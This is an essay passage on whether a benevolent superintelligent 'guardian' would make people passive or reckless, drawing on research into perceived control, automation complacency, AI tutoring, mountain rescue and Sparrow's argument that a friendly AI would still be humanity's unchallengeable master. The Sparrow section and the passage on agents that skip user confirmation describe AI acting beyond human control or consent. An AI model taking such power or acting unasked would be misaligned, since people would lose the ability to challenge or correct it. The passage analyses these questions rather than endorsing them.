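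Van Elk and Lodder also ran seven experiments, reported in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*. Threatening people's control did not increase magical thinking, paranormal beliefs, belief in conspiracies or the tendency to detect other beings. These results contradict the six experiments in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008), in which people who lacked control saw images in random noise and were more likely to perceive conspiracies.

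In *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) combined published and unpublished studies and found no significant overall effect. The average difference between the groups was a twentieth of a standard deviation. The predicted effect was more likely to appear in studies that measured belief in specific conspiracy theories than in those that measured belief in conspiracies in general.

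Conspiracy beliefs can also make the world seem orderly, because they attribute events to a powerful enemy. Gibbs and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes prefer to blame a hostile group rather than chance. So even if the theory is right, people who felt powerless under a guardian might suspect it of secretly working against them. They would then trust it less, and the loop would stop.

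### Politicians and parties

Losing control can also turn people against those in power. *Political change as group-based control* (Rodríguez-López, de Lemus and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in Spain and France after the 2008 financial crisis. In four of them, reminding people of their lack of control reduced support for the main traditional conservative party. In the first experiment, 146 Spaniards read that experts thought the economic crisis was controllable, read that experts thought it was not, or read about sport. Support for the conservative party averaged 23 out of 100 in the first group and 10 in the second.

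Rodríguez-López and colleagues suggest that people who feel powerless look for a group that can act effectively, and reject leaders who seem unable to. But the party governed Spain at the time, so an uncontrollable crisis may simply have made people think worse of it. Reading about the crisis also had no significant effect on how much control people felt they had over their lives. If the researchers' explanation is right, people would be more likely to trust a guardian that visibly stopped disasters than a government that seemed helpless.

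Gąsiorowska and Szatkowska (2026), in *Sense of Control and Voting Preferences*, tested whether losing control makes voters want a strong leader. They asked 100 students in Warsaw to recall an important situation in which they had either felt in control or completely lost it. Each student then read a leaflet about a fictitious candidate, who promised either equality and participation or strength and order. The scores below combine the students' willingness to vote for the candidate and for the candidate's party:

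| | Recalled being in control | Recalled losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidate | 10.25 | 7.00 |
| Authoritarian candidate | 6.42 | 8.25 |

Loss of control was clearly associated with less support for the democrat, but the increase in support for the authoritarian could be due to chance (p = 0.072). The experiment had no neutral group, so recalling control may have made the democrat more attractive, rather than loss of control making him less attractive. A survey in *Dangerous Worldview and Perceived Sociopolitical Control* fits the theory better. People who thought citizens had little influence over politics held more authoritarian views, and in turn trusted an authoritarian leader more. But authoritarian people may also be more inclined to think that ordinary citizens can't change much.

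### Trust that makes a threat seem smaller

Feeling powerless may make people rely more on the trust they already have in a protector, even if it does not increase that trust. *Trust is good, control is better* (2024) reports three surveys, with 1,938 participants, about the coronavirus pandemic, climate change and the suffering of farmed animals. People who lacked control over a threat seemed to judge how serious it was partly by whether they believed the government meant well. Those who trusted the government's intentions saw less of a threat, and people who saw less of a threat tended to do less about it themselves and give less support to policies against it.

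This is more direct evidence of passivity than the experiments on belief in God. The effect does not require a loop, so a guardian that people knew to be benevolent could produce it from the start. But the surveys measured everything at one time, so people who had already decided to do nothing may have reassured themselves that the government would cope. And if a guardian really had removed most of the danger, people would be right to feel less threatened.

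### Whether a protector makes people feel powerless

The loop can begin only if a guardian reduces people's sense of control. The remaining experiment by Kay and colleagues tested nearly the reverse. People pressed a key to try to make a green circle appear on a screen, although they had no influence over it. Those who had first watched a video that made the government look incompetent were more likely to think they controlled the circle. A very competent protector might therefore make people feel less in control, though in this experiment that would only have kept them from a false belief.

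In another experiment by Laurin, Kay and Moscovitch, described by Patheos, people imagined being alone at night with someone pursuing them. In one version they saved themselves by phoning the police, and in the other the police turned up without being called. The researchers used the second version to make people feel less in control. Those it made anxious were more religious than those who stayed calm, but anxiety made no difference among people who had imagined phoning for help. However, Hoogeveen and colleagues note that the published graph suggests no overall difference in religious belief between the two versions.

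The police protect people in both stories, but in only one does the person's own action bring them. A guardian that came when called might therefore preserve people's sense of control better than one that stepped in unasked. People could not call a hidden guardian, but they would have no reason to feel powerless because of rescues they did not know about.

The Kenyan trial of guaranteed income provides the best evidence that outside help can reduce people's sense of control, although the payments did not make people passive.

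It is hard to predict how help will affect people's sense of control. Hilbert, Noordewier and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Financial Scarcity and Perceived Control Across 51 Societies*, surveyed 12,779 people and found that in most societies, those who struggled for money felt less in control of their lives. The overall correlation was −0.18, but it ranged from −0.51 in Sweden to 0.31 in Algeria. The link was weaker where there was less welfare. Hilbert and colleagues had expected the opposite, because generous welfare would let people rely on the state.

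This result gives little support to the idea that a helpful state restores people's sense of control, but it does not show that welfare makes people feel powerless. Societies with less welfare also tend to be poorer, more traditional and less individualistic, and being short of money may feel less like a personal failure when many others are too. In generous welfare states, those who still struggle may be the people the system has failed to reach. Religion looked more helpful, since Hilbert and colleagues found a weaker link between money problems and feeling powerless among more religious people.

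### How far the loop could go

The loop also conflicts with the last stage of the theory, in which trusting an outside power helps people regain their sense of control. Gibbs and colleagues describe a study of members of ethnic minorities in Canada. Those who read that their society was becoming fairer became more motivated to pursue their long-term goals than those who read something irrelevant. Research on belief in a predictable God suggests a similar effect.

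Suppose the announcement of a guardian lowers people's sense of control by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and each lost point raises their trust in the guardian by 0.2 points. If each extra point of trust then lowers their sense of control by another 0.5 points, the first round adds 1 point to the loss, the next adds 0.1, and the total settles at about 11 points. If each extra point of trust instead restores 0.5 points of control, the total loss settles at about 9 points. The loss would keep growing only if each extra point of trust lowered people's sense of control by at least 5 points.

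The evidence on belief in God gives little reason to think that the link from powerlessness to trust is even this strong, and the results on governments and politicians are mixed. The link may also be weaker outside the West, where researchers have done few of the experiments. Gibbs and colleagues argue that people who see themselves mainly as part of a group find a lack of personal control less threatening. The Kenyan trial supports the claim that help can make people feel less in control, but none of these studies lasted long enough to show whether growing trust then made people feel even more powerless.

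How much personal control people lost would depend on what the guardian did. Most people already have almost no control over invasions or engineered pandemics, so a guardian that acted only as a night watchman would take little from them, though generals and health ministers might notice the loss. A guardian like Goertzel's nanny, which also provided food, housing and medical care, would take over things people now manage for themselves every day.

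## Reliance on automation and AI assistance

Machines already do tasks that people used to do themselves, which can make people less vigilant or less skilled. A driver who reads messages while the car steers is not paying attention but can still drive. After ten years of letting the car park itself, a driver may be unable to park even when watching the mirrors closely. Vigilance can return as soon as someone has a reason to look up, but skill takes practice to rebuild.

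### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Psychologists call this loss of vigilance automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the gauges. They had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. People caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept changing.

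Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. Experts are as prone to it as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that the more reliable a machine is, the less well people monitor it. Varying a machine's reliability keeps people alert, much as central bankers hoped that uncertainty about rescues would, but it requires the machine to fail more often than necessary.

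A more reliable machine can make patients safer even if the person checking it becomes complacent. Suppose a machine fills 10,000 prescriptions a month and gets 100 wrong. A pharmacist catches 80 of these, so 20 reach patients. A better machine gets only 10 wrong, but the pharmacist, who now rarely finds a mistake, catches just 3, so 7 reach patients. Only 2 would have if the pharmacist had stayed alert, so complacency offsets about 28% of the expected reduction in errors reaching patients. Even if the pharmacist stopped checking altogether, only 10 would reach patients, half as many as with the first machine.

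Partly automated cars have a less impressive record. They steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published a trial it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After a month with such a system, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking their hands off the wheel. The trial had only 20 drivers, and some had cars without automatic steering. In a 2024 IIHS study, Tesla drivers learned to respond promptly to the car's attention warnings and did other things between warnings.

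The IIHS also reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. By contrast, it estimates that automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is close, roughly halves crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. Drivers with emergency braking still have to steer and brake for themselves, so they have less opportunity to stop watching the road. A guardian that stepped in only at the last moment might keep people vigilant in the same way.

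### Doctors who sometimes work without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and an AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI after four Polish centres introduced such a system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. They found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

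The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they did not assign the AI at random. Once doctors could choose whether to use AI, they may have examined different kinds of patients without it. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

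| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost vigilance more than skill. A doctor who is used to the AI drawing a box around each growth may search the rest of the screen less thoroughly. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on.

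The Norwegian trial is not fully reassuring, however. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had gained about 17 months of experience by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

### Learning with the answer at hand

People who rely on a machine while learning a skill may never acquire it themselves. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with a plain chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that they sat unaided. Students with a version built to give hints instead of answers did 127% better than those without AI in practice, and about as well on the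 exam. Teachers had also supplied this version with correct solutions and common mistakes, so the two versions differed in more than the hints.

Adults who already know their trade can also learn less when they have AI assistance. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers completed two tasks with a code library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

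AI help may also make people give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. Some had an AI assistant for a series of problems, which the researchers then removed without warning. Everyone finished with three problems to solve alone and could skip any of them:

| | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
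|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The harm was probably smaller than the first result suggests. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems, but people with AI could solve enough of them without understanding fractions. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap in solve rates shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

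People who had just had help gave up more often, which is some of the most direct evidence of passivity in research on protection. But the help lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether the effect would last a day or grow over a year.

### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Longer trials in schools and universities have often had better results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. In half of the 48 classrooms, teachers built some of their mathematics lessons around Google's AI tutor, which students used in pairs. These students ended up 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to lift a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. Students who were already strong gained the most.

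The tutor asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave solutions in only 2%. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that students' requests for solutions fell from 25% of their questions in the first week to 10% in the last. Google was testing its own product, though an outside organisation wrote and ran the exams. Students using the tutor also worked in pairs and had class discussions, so the trial cannot isolate the tutor's effect.

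In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), lecturers designed their own AI tools. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations on exams that students mostly took on paper under supervision. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors did as well as human tutors at preparing students for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study.

In other trials, using AI more did not by itself raise exam scores. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial in a university course on mathematical proof. Students who got AI access early scored about 2.6 points higher than the others on homework and about 2.5 points lower on an exam without AI, though the exam difference could be chance. At a university in Chile, encouraging econometrics students to use an AI assistant built for their course raised reported use but not midterm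 results. Before the final exam, some students got guidance on using the assistant to learn, which improved their performance.

AI assistance probably improves learning modestly on average. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) combined 14 other experiments and found that AI raised learning by 0.19 standard deviations. In their own trial, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with ordinary AI tools did better on unaided tests, although some may have broken the rules on the first test.

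An employer or a government could easily miss a harmful effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show how well people work with AI, but not what they are learning to do without it. In the proof course, a lecturer who saw only the homework would have concluded that AI was helping.

### What decides whether help builds ability

A common explanation is that assistance builds ability when it gives hints but replaces ability when it gives answers. The Turkish experiment, the Sierra Leone trial and the programmers' habits are all consistent with this. In Shen and Tamkin's AI group, the 12 people who used the assistant to understand the code averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The 12 who relied on it to write or repair the code averaged about 33%. The two people who had the assistant write the code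 and then explain it averaged 86%, while the four who just pasted in its code averaged 39%.

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. The second fractions experiment shows how such self-selection can distort comparisons. People who used the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But people who had the AI and reported never using it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had it. AI use cannot explain that gap, since neither group used it. The people who ignored the assistant were probably more able or more determined, and the same could be partly true of those who asked for hints.

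Making people work alone before they use AI does not always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students material to study for a test and offered rewards for doing well. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read alone first.

Whether people expect to need a skill later may matter as much as the form of the help. The students in that trial had a reason to learn, because they would soon sit the test without the tutor. But the programmers were paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as they could, and the people solving fractions earned the same however many they got right. Under those terms, it made sense to use AI to save effort.

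*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar pattern in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not the case among those who also took part in two elite contests that evaluate contestants without AI. Knowing that they would have to perform without AI may have led these users to treat it as a teacher. The paper favours another possible explanation, that people who let AI do their practice never qualified for the contests.

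In the care model, practice is a precaution against having to manage without help. Suppose keeping up a skill takes $20 of someone's time each month, and lacking it when help is missing would cost $1,000. Practice is worthwhile if the chance of being without help in a given month is above 2%. A programmer whose assistant often makes mistakes should keep practising, while someone whose helper is always available and nearly always right may reasonably stop. People do not always judge this well. The Turkish students had an exam coming, and the plain chatbot still left them worse prepared for it.

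### When mistakes are cheap to undo

Developers of AI systems may also become less careful. AI agents do tasks for users, such as booking travel or paying deposits, and engineers are developing ways to reverse the agents' mistakes automatically. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that if reversing a mistake becomes easy and reliable, developers may let agents guess what users want instead of asking.

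Suppose an agent misunderstands 1% of requests, and each mistake costs $50. Asking the user to confirm every request saves an average of 50 cents, which is worthwhile if the interruption costs the user 10 cents. If software can undo a mistake for $2, asking saves only 2 cents, so the developer drops the confirmation step. As with the sprinkler in the kitchen, this is the right decision if the mistake costs only $2. However, software cannot recover a forfeited deposit or make someone forget an email. An agent that guesses more often will also make more of these mistakes, and the user will bear most of the harm.

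Bhatia and Neuman propose keeping the automatic repair but recording every use of it against the agent's reputation, so that the agent still faces a consequence. They present the danger as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured whether developers behave this way.

### A helper that is always there

People can decide for each task whether to use today's AI tools. A programmer can turn the assistant off for an afternoon, a school can hold an exam without it, and its mistakes give users a reason to check its work. A guardian would be present all the time and would hardly ever make a mistake, so people would have less reason to stay alert or keep practising whatever it took over. Studies of current tools may therefore understate how much vigilance and skill people would lose in those tasks under a guardian.

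People would lose much less skill under a night watchman than under a guardian like Goertzel's nanny, just as they would lose much less of their sense of control. Health officials seldom face a dangerous pandemic, so they keep their skills mainly through exercises and smaller outbreaks. They would still have both under a guardian that stopped only the worst pandemics. How much any lost skill matters depends on whether people ever have to manage without the guardian.

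A guardian could also teach officials if they knew it existed. It could let them handle a simulated epidemic, ask them questions as the tutor in Sierra Leone did, and explain afterwards what they had missed. It could prevent just as many epidemics if it stayed hidden, but it could not openly give anyone a hint.

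## A guardian that almost never fails

The protections that researchers have studied leave much of the danger in place. Drivers wearing seat belts still die in crashes, and insured patients still die under doctors' care. A superintelligent guardian might leave almost no danger, and recklessness can harm people only through the danger that remains. If a guardian caught every climber who fell, nobody would die from a fall, however many people climbed.

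### More climbers, fewer deaths

Suppose 1,000 people are considering a climb. Nobody goes if the chance of dying is 2%, and the number of climbers rises in a straight line as the risk falls:

| Risk of death per climb | Climbers | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8% | 100 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 500 | 5 |
| 0.2% | 900 | 1.8 |
| 0.01% | 995 | 0.1 |

Cutting the risk from 1.8% to 1% would save 0.8 lives if the same 100 people climbed. Instead, 400 more people join them and deaths rise by 3.2, an offset of 500%. But once the risk is down to 0.2%, almost everyone who might climb already does, so extra safety attracts few newcomers and deaths fall.

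Near-perfect protection cannot raise deaths by much. If 1,000 people each face a 0.01% risk of death, an average of 0.1 will die, which is only slightly more than the zero deaths on a mountain too dangerous for anyone to try. This limit holds even if the number of climbers does not rise at a steady rate as protection improves. People could exceed it only by climbing far more often or trying far more dangerous things. If a guardian saves all but one in 10,000 of the people who would otherwise die, then for five of the 1,000 to die each year, everyone would have to do something about once a week that would certainly kill them without the guardian.

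Economists call a hump of this kind a Laffer curve, after Arthur Laffer's argument that raising a tax rate increases revenue only up to a point. In *Too Safe to Be Safe*, Clark and Lee (1997) developed "rescue Laffer curves" for Mount McKinley (Denali) in Alaska. They argued that rescue efforts can cause more deaths than they prevent, because climbers respond differently in the short run and the long run.

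In the example, rescuers first cut the risk of death from 1.8% to 1% when only the usual 100 climbers are on the mountain, so deaths fall from 1.8 to 1. As word spreads, 500 people come and 5 die. If the government then ended the rescues, those 500 climbers would face the old risk, and 9 would die before the crowds thinned. Clark and Lee likewise describe governments as trapped, because politicians cannot propose changes that would be in everyone's interest.

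Justin Ross summarises their evidence in a message quoted in *How Will Mountain Climbers Adapt to Climate Change?* (2012). After a public rescue operation began, each climb became less likely to kill, but so many more people climbed that total deaths rose. Rescue may not have attracted all the extra climbers, since mountaineering could have become more popular anyway. The National Park Service's *Annual Mountaineering Summaries* record that 362 people registered to climb Denali in 1975. *Mountaineering fatalities on Denali* (McIntosh, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) reports over 1,000 climbers a year by the 2000s.

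Later, protection improved and deaths fell. After the deadliest season, in 1992, the Park Service increased its patrols and stationed a high-altitude rescue helicopter nearby, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Special Dangers Face McKinley Climbers*. McIntosh and colleagues found that deaths fell by 53% after registration became mandatory for climbers in 1995. Part of this fall may reflect the unusually bad years before it, but better rescue evidently did not keep pushing deaths up. The National Park Service reported in 2010 that the number of climbers had been roughly flat since 2002.

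On Everest, deaths barely changed while successful climbs rose sharply. *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* (Huey, Carroll and colleagues, 2020) compared people making their first attempt in 1990–2005 with those in 2006–2019, on the usual spring routes. The number of climbers rose from 1,916 to 3,408, and fewer of them had climbed in Nepal before. The death rate fell from 1.7% to 1.1% among men and from 1.9% to 0.5% among women, though both falls could be due to chance.

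These rates imply about 33 deaths in the earlier period and 34 in the later one, which covers four fewer seasons. The number of people who reached the summit rose from about 630 to about 2,200. Judged by the number of deaths alone, the extra safety would seem to have achieved nothing. Huey and colleagues suggest that better weather forecasts, fixed ropes and equipment helped, but warn that such records cannot establish causes.

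### When dropping care is sensible

In the kitchen example, a cook with no guardian who stays by the stove loses $80 on average, $40 in time and $40 in fire damage. If a guardian prevents 99% of the damage, staying costs $40.40 and wandering off costs $1. The cook should therefore leave, and ends up $79 better off than a careful cook with no guardian.

A guardian that almost never fails prevents almost all the damage from unattended stoves, whereas full insurance only pays for it. An observer might call the cooks' behavior moral hazard, but they are like people who stop boiling their drinking water once the city provides a clean supply.

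### If the guardian fails or leaves

People who have stopped taking care may also forget how to. Suppose they would lose $150 each if the guardian were absent, more than the $100 that careless cooks lost before, because they no longer know how to put out a fire. If the guardian is absent for a share q of the time, their average loss is

150q + 1 × (1 − q).

This reaches $80 when q is 79/149, or about 53%, so the guardian would have to be absent more than half the time to be worse than having no guardian.

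Staying careful just in case is also expensive. A cook who always watches the stove loses $40.40 while the guardian is present and $80 while it is absent. The guardian would have to be absent more than 36% of the time for this to be better than relying on it. Cheaper preparations are worthwhile at much lower rates of absence. If $5 worth of fire drills cut the loss during an absence from $150 to $100, they would pay for themselves once the guardian was absent more than 10% of the time.

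These sums assume that good years can make up for bad ones. That is reasonable if a failure burns down some kitchens and leaves the neighbours able to help, but not if it strikes everyone at once and nobody can undo it. No good years would follow an existential catastrophe, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces the world's welfare to about zero.

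Suppose that without a guardian, people would face a 10 in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe each year. A guardian cuts this to 1 in 10,000, even after allowing for people's carelessness, but they come to depend on it so completely for food and medicine that everyone will die if it ever fails. The guardian is then worse than none if its own chance of failing is above 9 in 10,000 a year, so it would have to last more than 1,100 years on average to be worth having. A 1 in 100 chance of failing each year would be excellent for a system that prevents kitchen fires, but here it would make a catastrophe about ten times as likely as it would be with no guardian.

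People acting sensibly on their own would not solve this problem. Suppose it costs a farmer $40 a year to keep up the skill of growing food without the guardian, and this reduces the expected loss of each of 1,000 people by $1. The skill is worth $1,000 to the community but only $1 to the farmer, so the farmer will let it lapse. The community could pay some farmers to keep practising, as countries pay reserve soldiers. With enough farmers and stored seed, the survivors of the guardian's failure might be able to recover.

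### Harms outside the protection

A guardian might prevent deaths but not other injuries. Suppose one climber in 50 gets frostbite whatever the guardian does. When the risk of death is 1.8%, two of the 100 climbers get frostbite. When the guardian cuts that risk to 0.01%, about 20 of the 995 climbers do. The number of frostbite cases rises tenfold because the lower risk of death leads more people to climb. Most people would accept this in exchange for fewer deaths, but they might object if the extra harm fell on someone else.

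The National Park Service's *Troubling Trends* describes teams on Denali that became too exhausted or sick to get back to their camp at 14,000 feet. Other climbers had to feed them and squeeze them into their tents, and some of those who helped lost their own chance to reach the summit. Rangers suggest that climbers test their plans by asking, "Would you attempt this strategy if you were entirely alone on this mountain?"

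Mountain rescues in the Alps have become more common since the 1990s, in both absolute and relative terms, while the rate of fatal accidents has fallen, according to *Stranded because of exhaustion while high-altitude mountaineering in the Swiss Alps*. Stranded climbers account for the largest share of the rescues. The increase could mean that climbers take on more than they can manage, but mobile phones also let people call for help they would once have had to do without.

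Human rescuers share the danger with the people they rescue. The Miami Herald reported that five people had died on Denali in the 2026 season, including the first climbing ranger to die in more than 25 years. A guardian that rescued people with machines would not put rangers at risk, so it would have less reason to discourage climbers who might need help.

### Help with conditions

A guardian could attach conditions to its help to discourage the carelessness that still did harm. Insurers already try to do this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for developers of advanced AI, lists deductibles, monitoring, higher prices for risky customers, coaching, and refusing cover to anyone who does not meet a safety standard.

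Rescuers find it hard to judge who has been careless. The American Alpine Institute's *The Cost of Search and Rescue* argues that only someone with deep knowledge of a sport can fairly call a person reckless. For example, a long-distance hiker with very little equipment may look careless to an outsider. The paper also warns that people who fear a bill may call for help too late, which puts rescuers in more danger too.

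Some governments charge anyway. New Hampshire billed a teenager $25,238 for his rescue because it considered him negligent, a case Gonzales discusses in *$earch + Rescue*. French authorities have proposed a heavy fine for people who need rescue because of reckless behaviour, according to ExplorersWeb's *France Debates Whether to Charge for Rescues of Reckless Climbers*. French rescuers carried out nearly 10,000 operations in 2024. An operation with a helicopter and specialised staff costs €10,780 on average.

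A guardian that saw everything people did would know how well the hiker had prepared, and it would not have to wait for a call. If it could also keep its word, it could rescue everyone and still charge the careless. Parents often cannot do this, because they miss much of what their children do and relent when the children cry.

Even so, the guardian should base the charge on the harm that carelessness causes. When it prevents 99% of fire damage, leaving the stove adds only 60 cents to the average damage. A $41 charge would keep the cook at the stove, wasting $40 of time to prevent 60 cents of damage. If the damage falls on a neighbour, a 60-cent charge is enough, and the cook can pay it and leave. Larger charges make sense for dangers it cannot control, or to preserve skills that everyone would need if the guardian failed.

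The guardian could also set conditions before anyone is in danger. Climbers on Denali must register 60 days in advance, and the National Park Service's *1996 Mtnrg Summary* explains that rangers use this time to suggest suitable routes and equipment. The rangers can therefore insist on preparation without threatening to abandon anyone on the mountain, a threat a Samaritan would struggle to carry out.

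Climbers also had to pay a $150 fee from 1995, but it covered little of the cost of their protection. By 2010 the fee was $200 and covered only 17% of the cost of the mountaineering programme. The National Park Service attributes the fall in deaths and serious injuries to the education and rescue preparations that the fee helped to fund. If that is right, climbers became safer mainly because rangers taught them more, rather than because they had to pay.

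### A kind master

A guardian that watched everyone and charged them for their conduct would have enormous power, even if it used that power kindly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to the power itself. He follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are not free if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. A dog with a kind owner, for example, can roam the house only as long as the owner allows it.

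On this view, citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. They could not overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow considers the case where designers guarantee that their AI will never want to act against humanity. He replies that people would still be at its mercy unless the AI were incapable of wanting this. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and warns that the results could be very bad if its fixed idea of people's interests differed from their own.

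This objection is separate from moral hazard, since it would apply just as strongly if everyone remained careful and hard-working. Hiding the guardian would not answer it, because people cannot challenge a power they do not know about. Limiting the guardian to a night watchman's duties would not answer it either, since Sparrow objects to what an AI could do as well as to what it does.

Sparrow thinks people would instead try to please the AI in case it turned against them, as pets try to please their owners. That would make them timid rather than reckless, and a guardian that attached conditions to its help might encourage this timidity. He also accepts that people might, in some circumstances, be right to agree to become an AI's pets. People who face a high risk of extinction without a guardian might reasonably decide that they are in such circumstances.

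### Purpose when nothing needs doing

People might become passive under a guardian that never let anyone get hurt. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which advanced technology makes human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" and asks what would then give life meaning.

*Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts Bostrom's world with the "shallow" utopias of earlier writers, in which people still have problems but handle them better. Losing one's job would be only part of the change. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) explains that AI could do better at almost anything people might try, even their own personal enrichment. Technology could also reshape human nature, so a woman who practises the piano every day might wonder why she bothers if a machine could give her the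 skill overnight.

This passivity has a different cause from moral hazard. The pianist would stop because her practice no longer achieved anything she could not get without it, not because she was relying on someone to rescue her. A night watchman would not create this problem. Goertzel's nanny might come closer, but the trials of guaranteed income cannot show how people would respond, since the recipients could still do useful work.

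Bostrom does not claim to know that people would be miserable. In a passage quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, he compares deep utopia to a particle accelerator because its extreme conditions let people study the basic parts of their values. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, collects readers' complaints that he surveys the possible answers but runs out of time before settling on one.

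One answer is that people already find purpose in things that nobody needs them to do. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in a utopia would play games, which he defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Mountaineering fits this definition well, since people climb mountains even though they could sometimes reach the top by helicopter. Other purposes depend on a particular person, as when a bride wants her father at her wedding and will not accept a machine in his place, even if it is more charming.

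These replies work better for some purposes than for others. A doctor who values her work because patients would die without her could not replace it with a game. A climber would lose less, if the guardian caught people who fell but did not carry them to the summit. But some climbers value the danger itself, and even the Park Service tries to balance safety with adventure, according to McIntosh and colleagues. A guardian could let such climbers refuse its protection, but then it would have to let some of them die.
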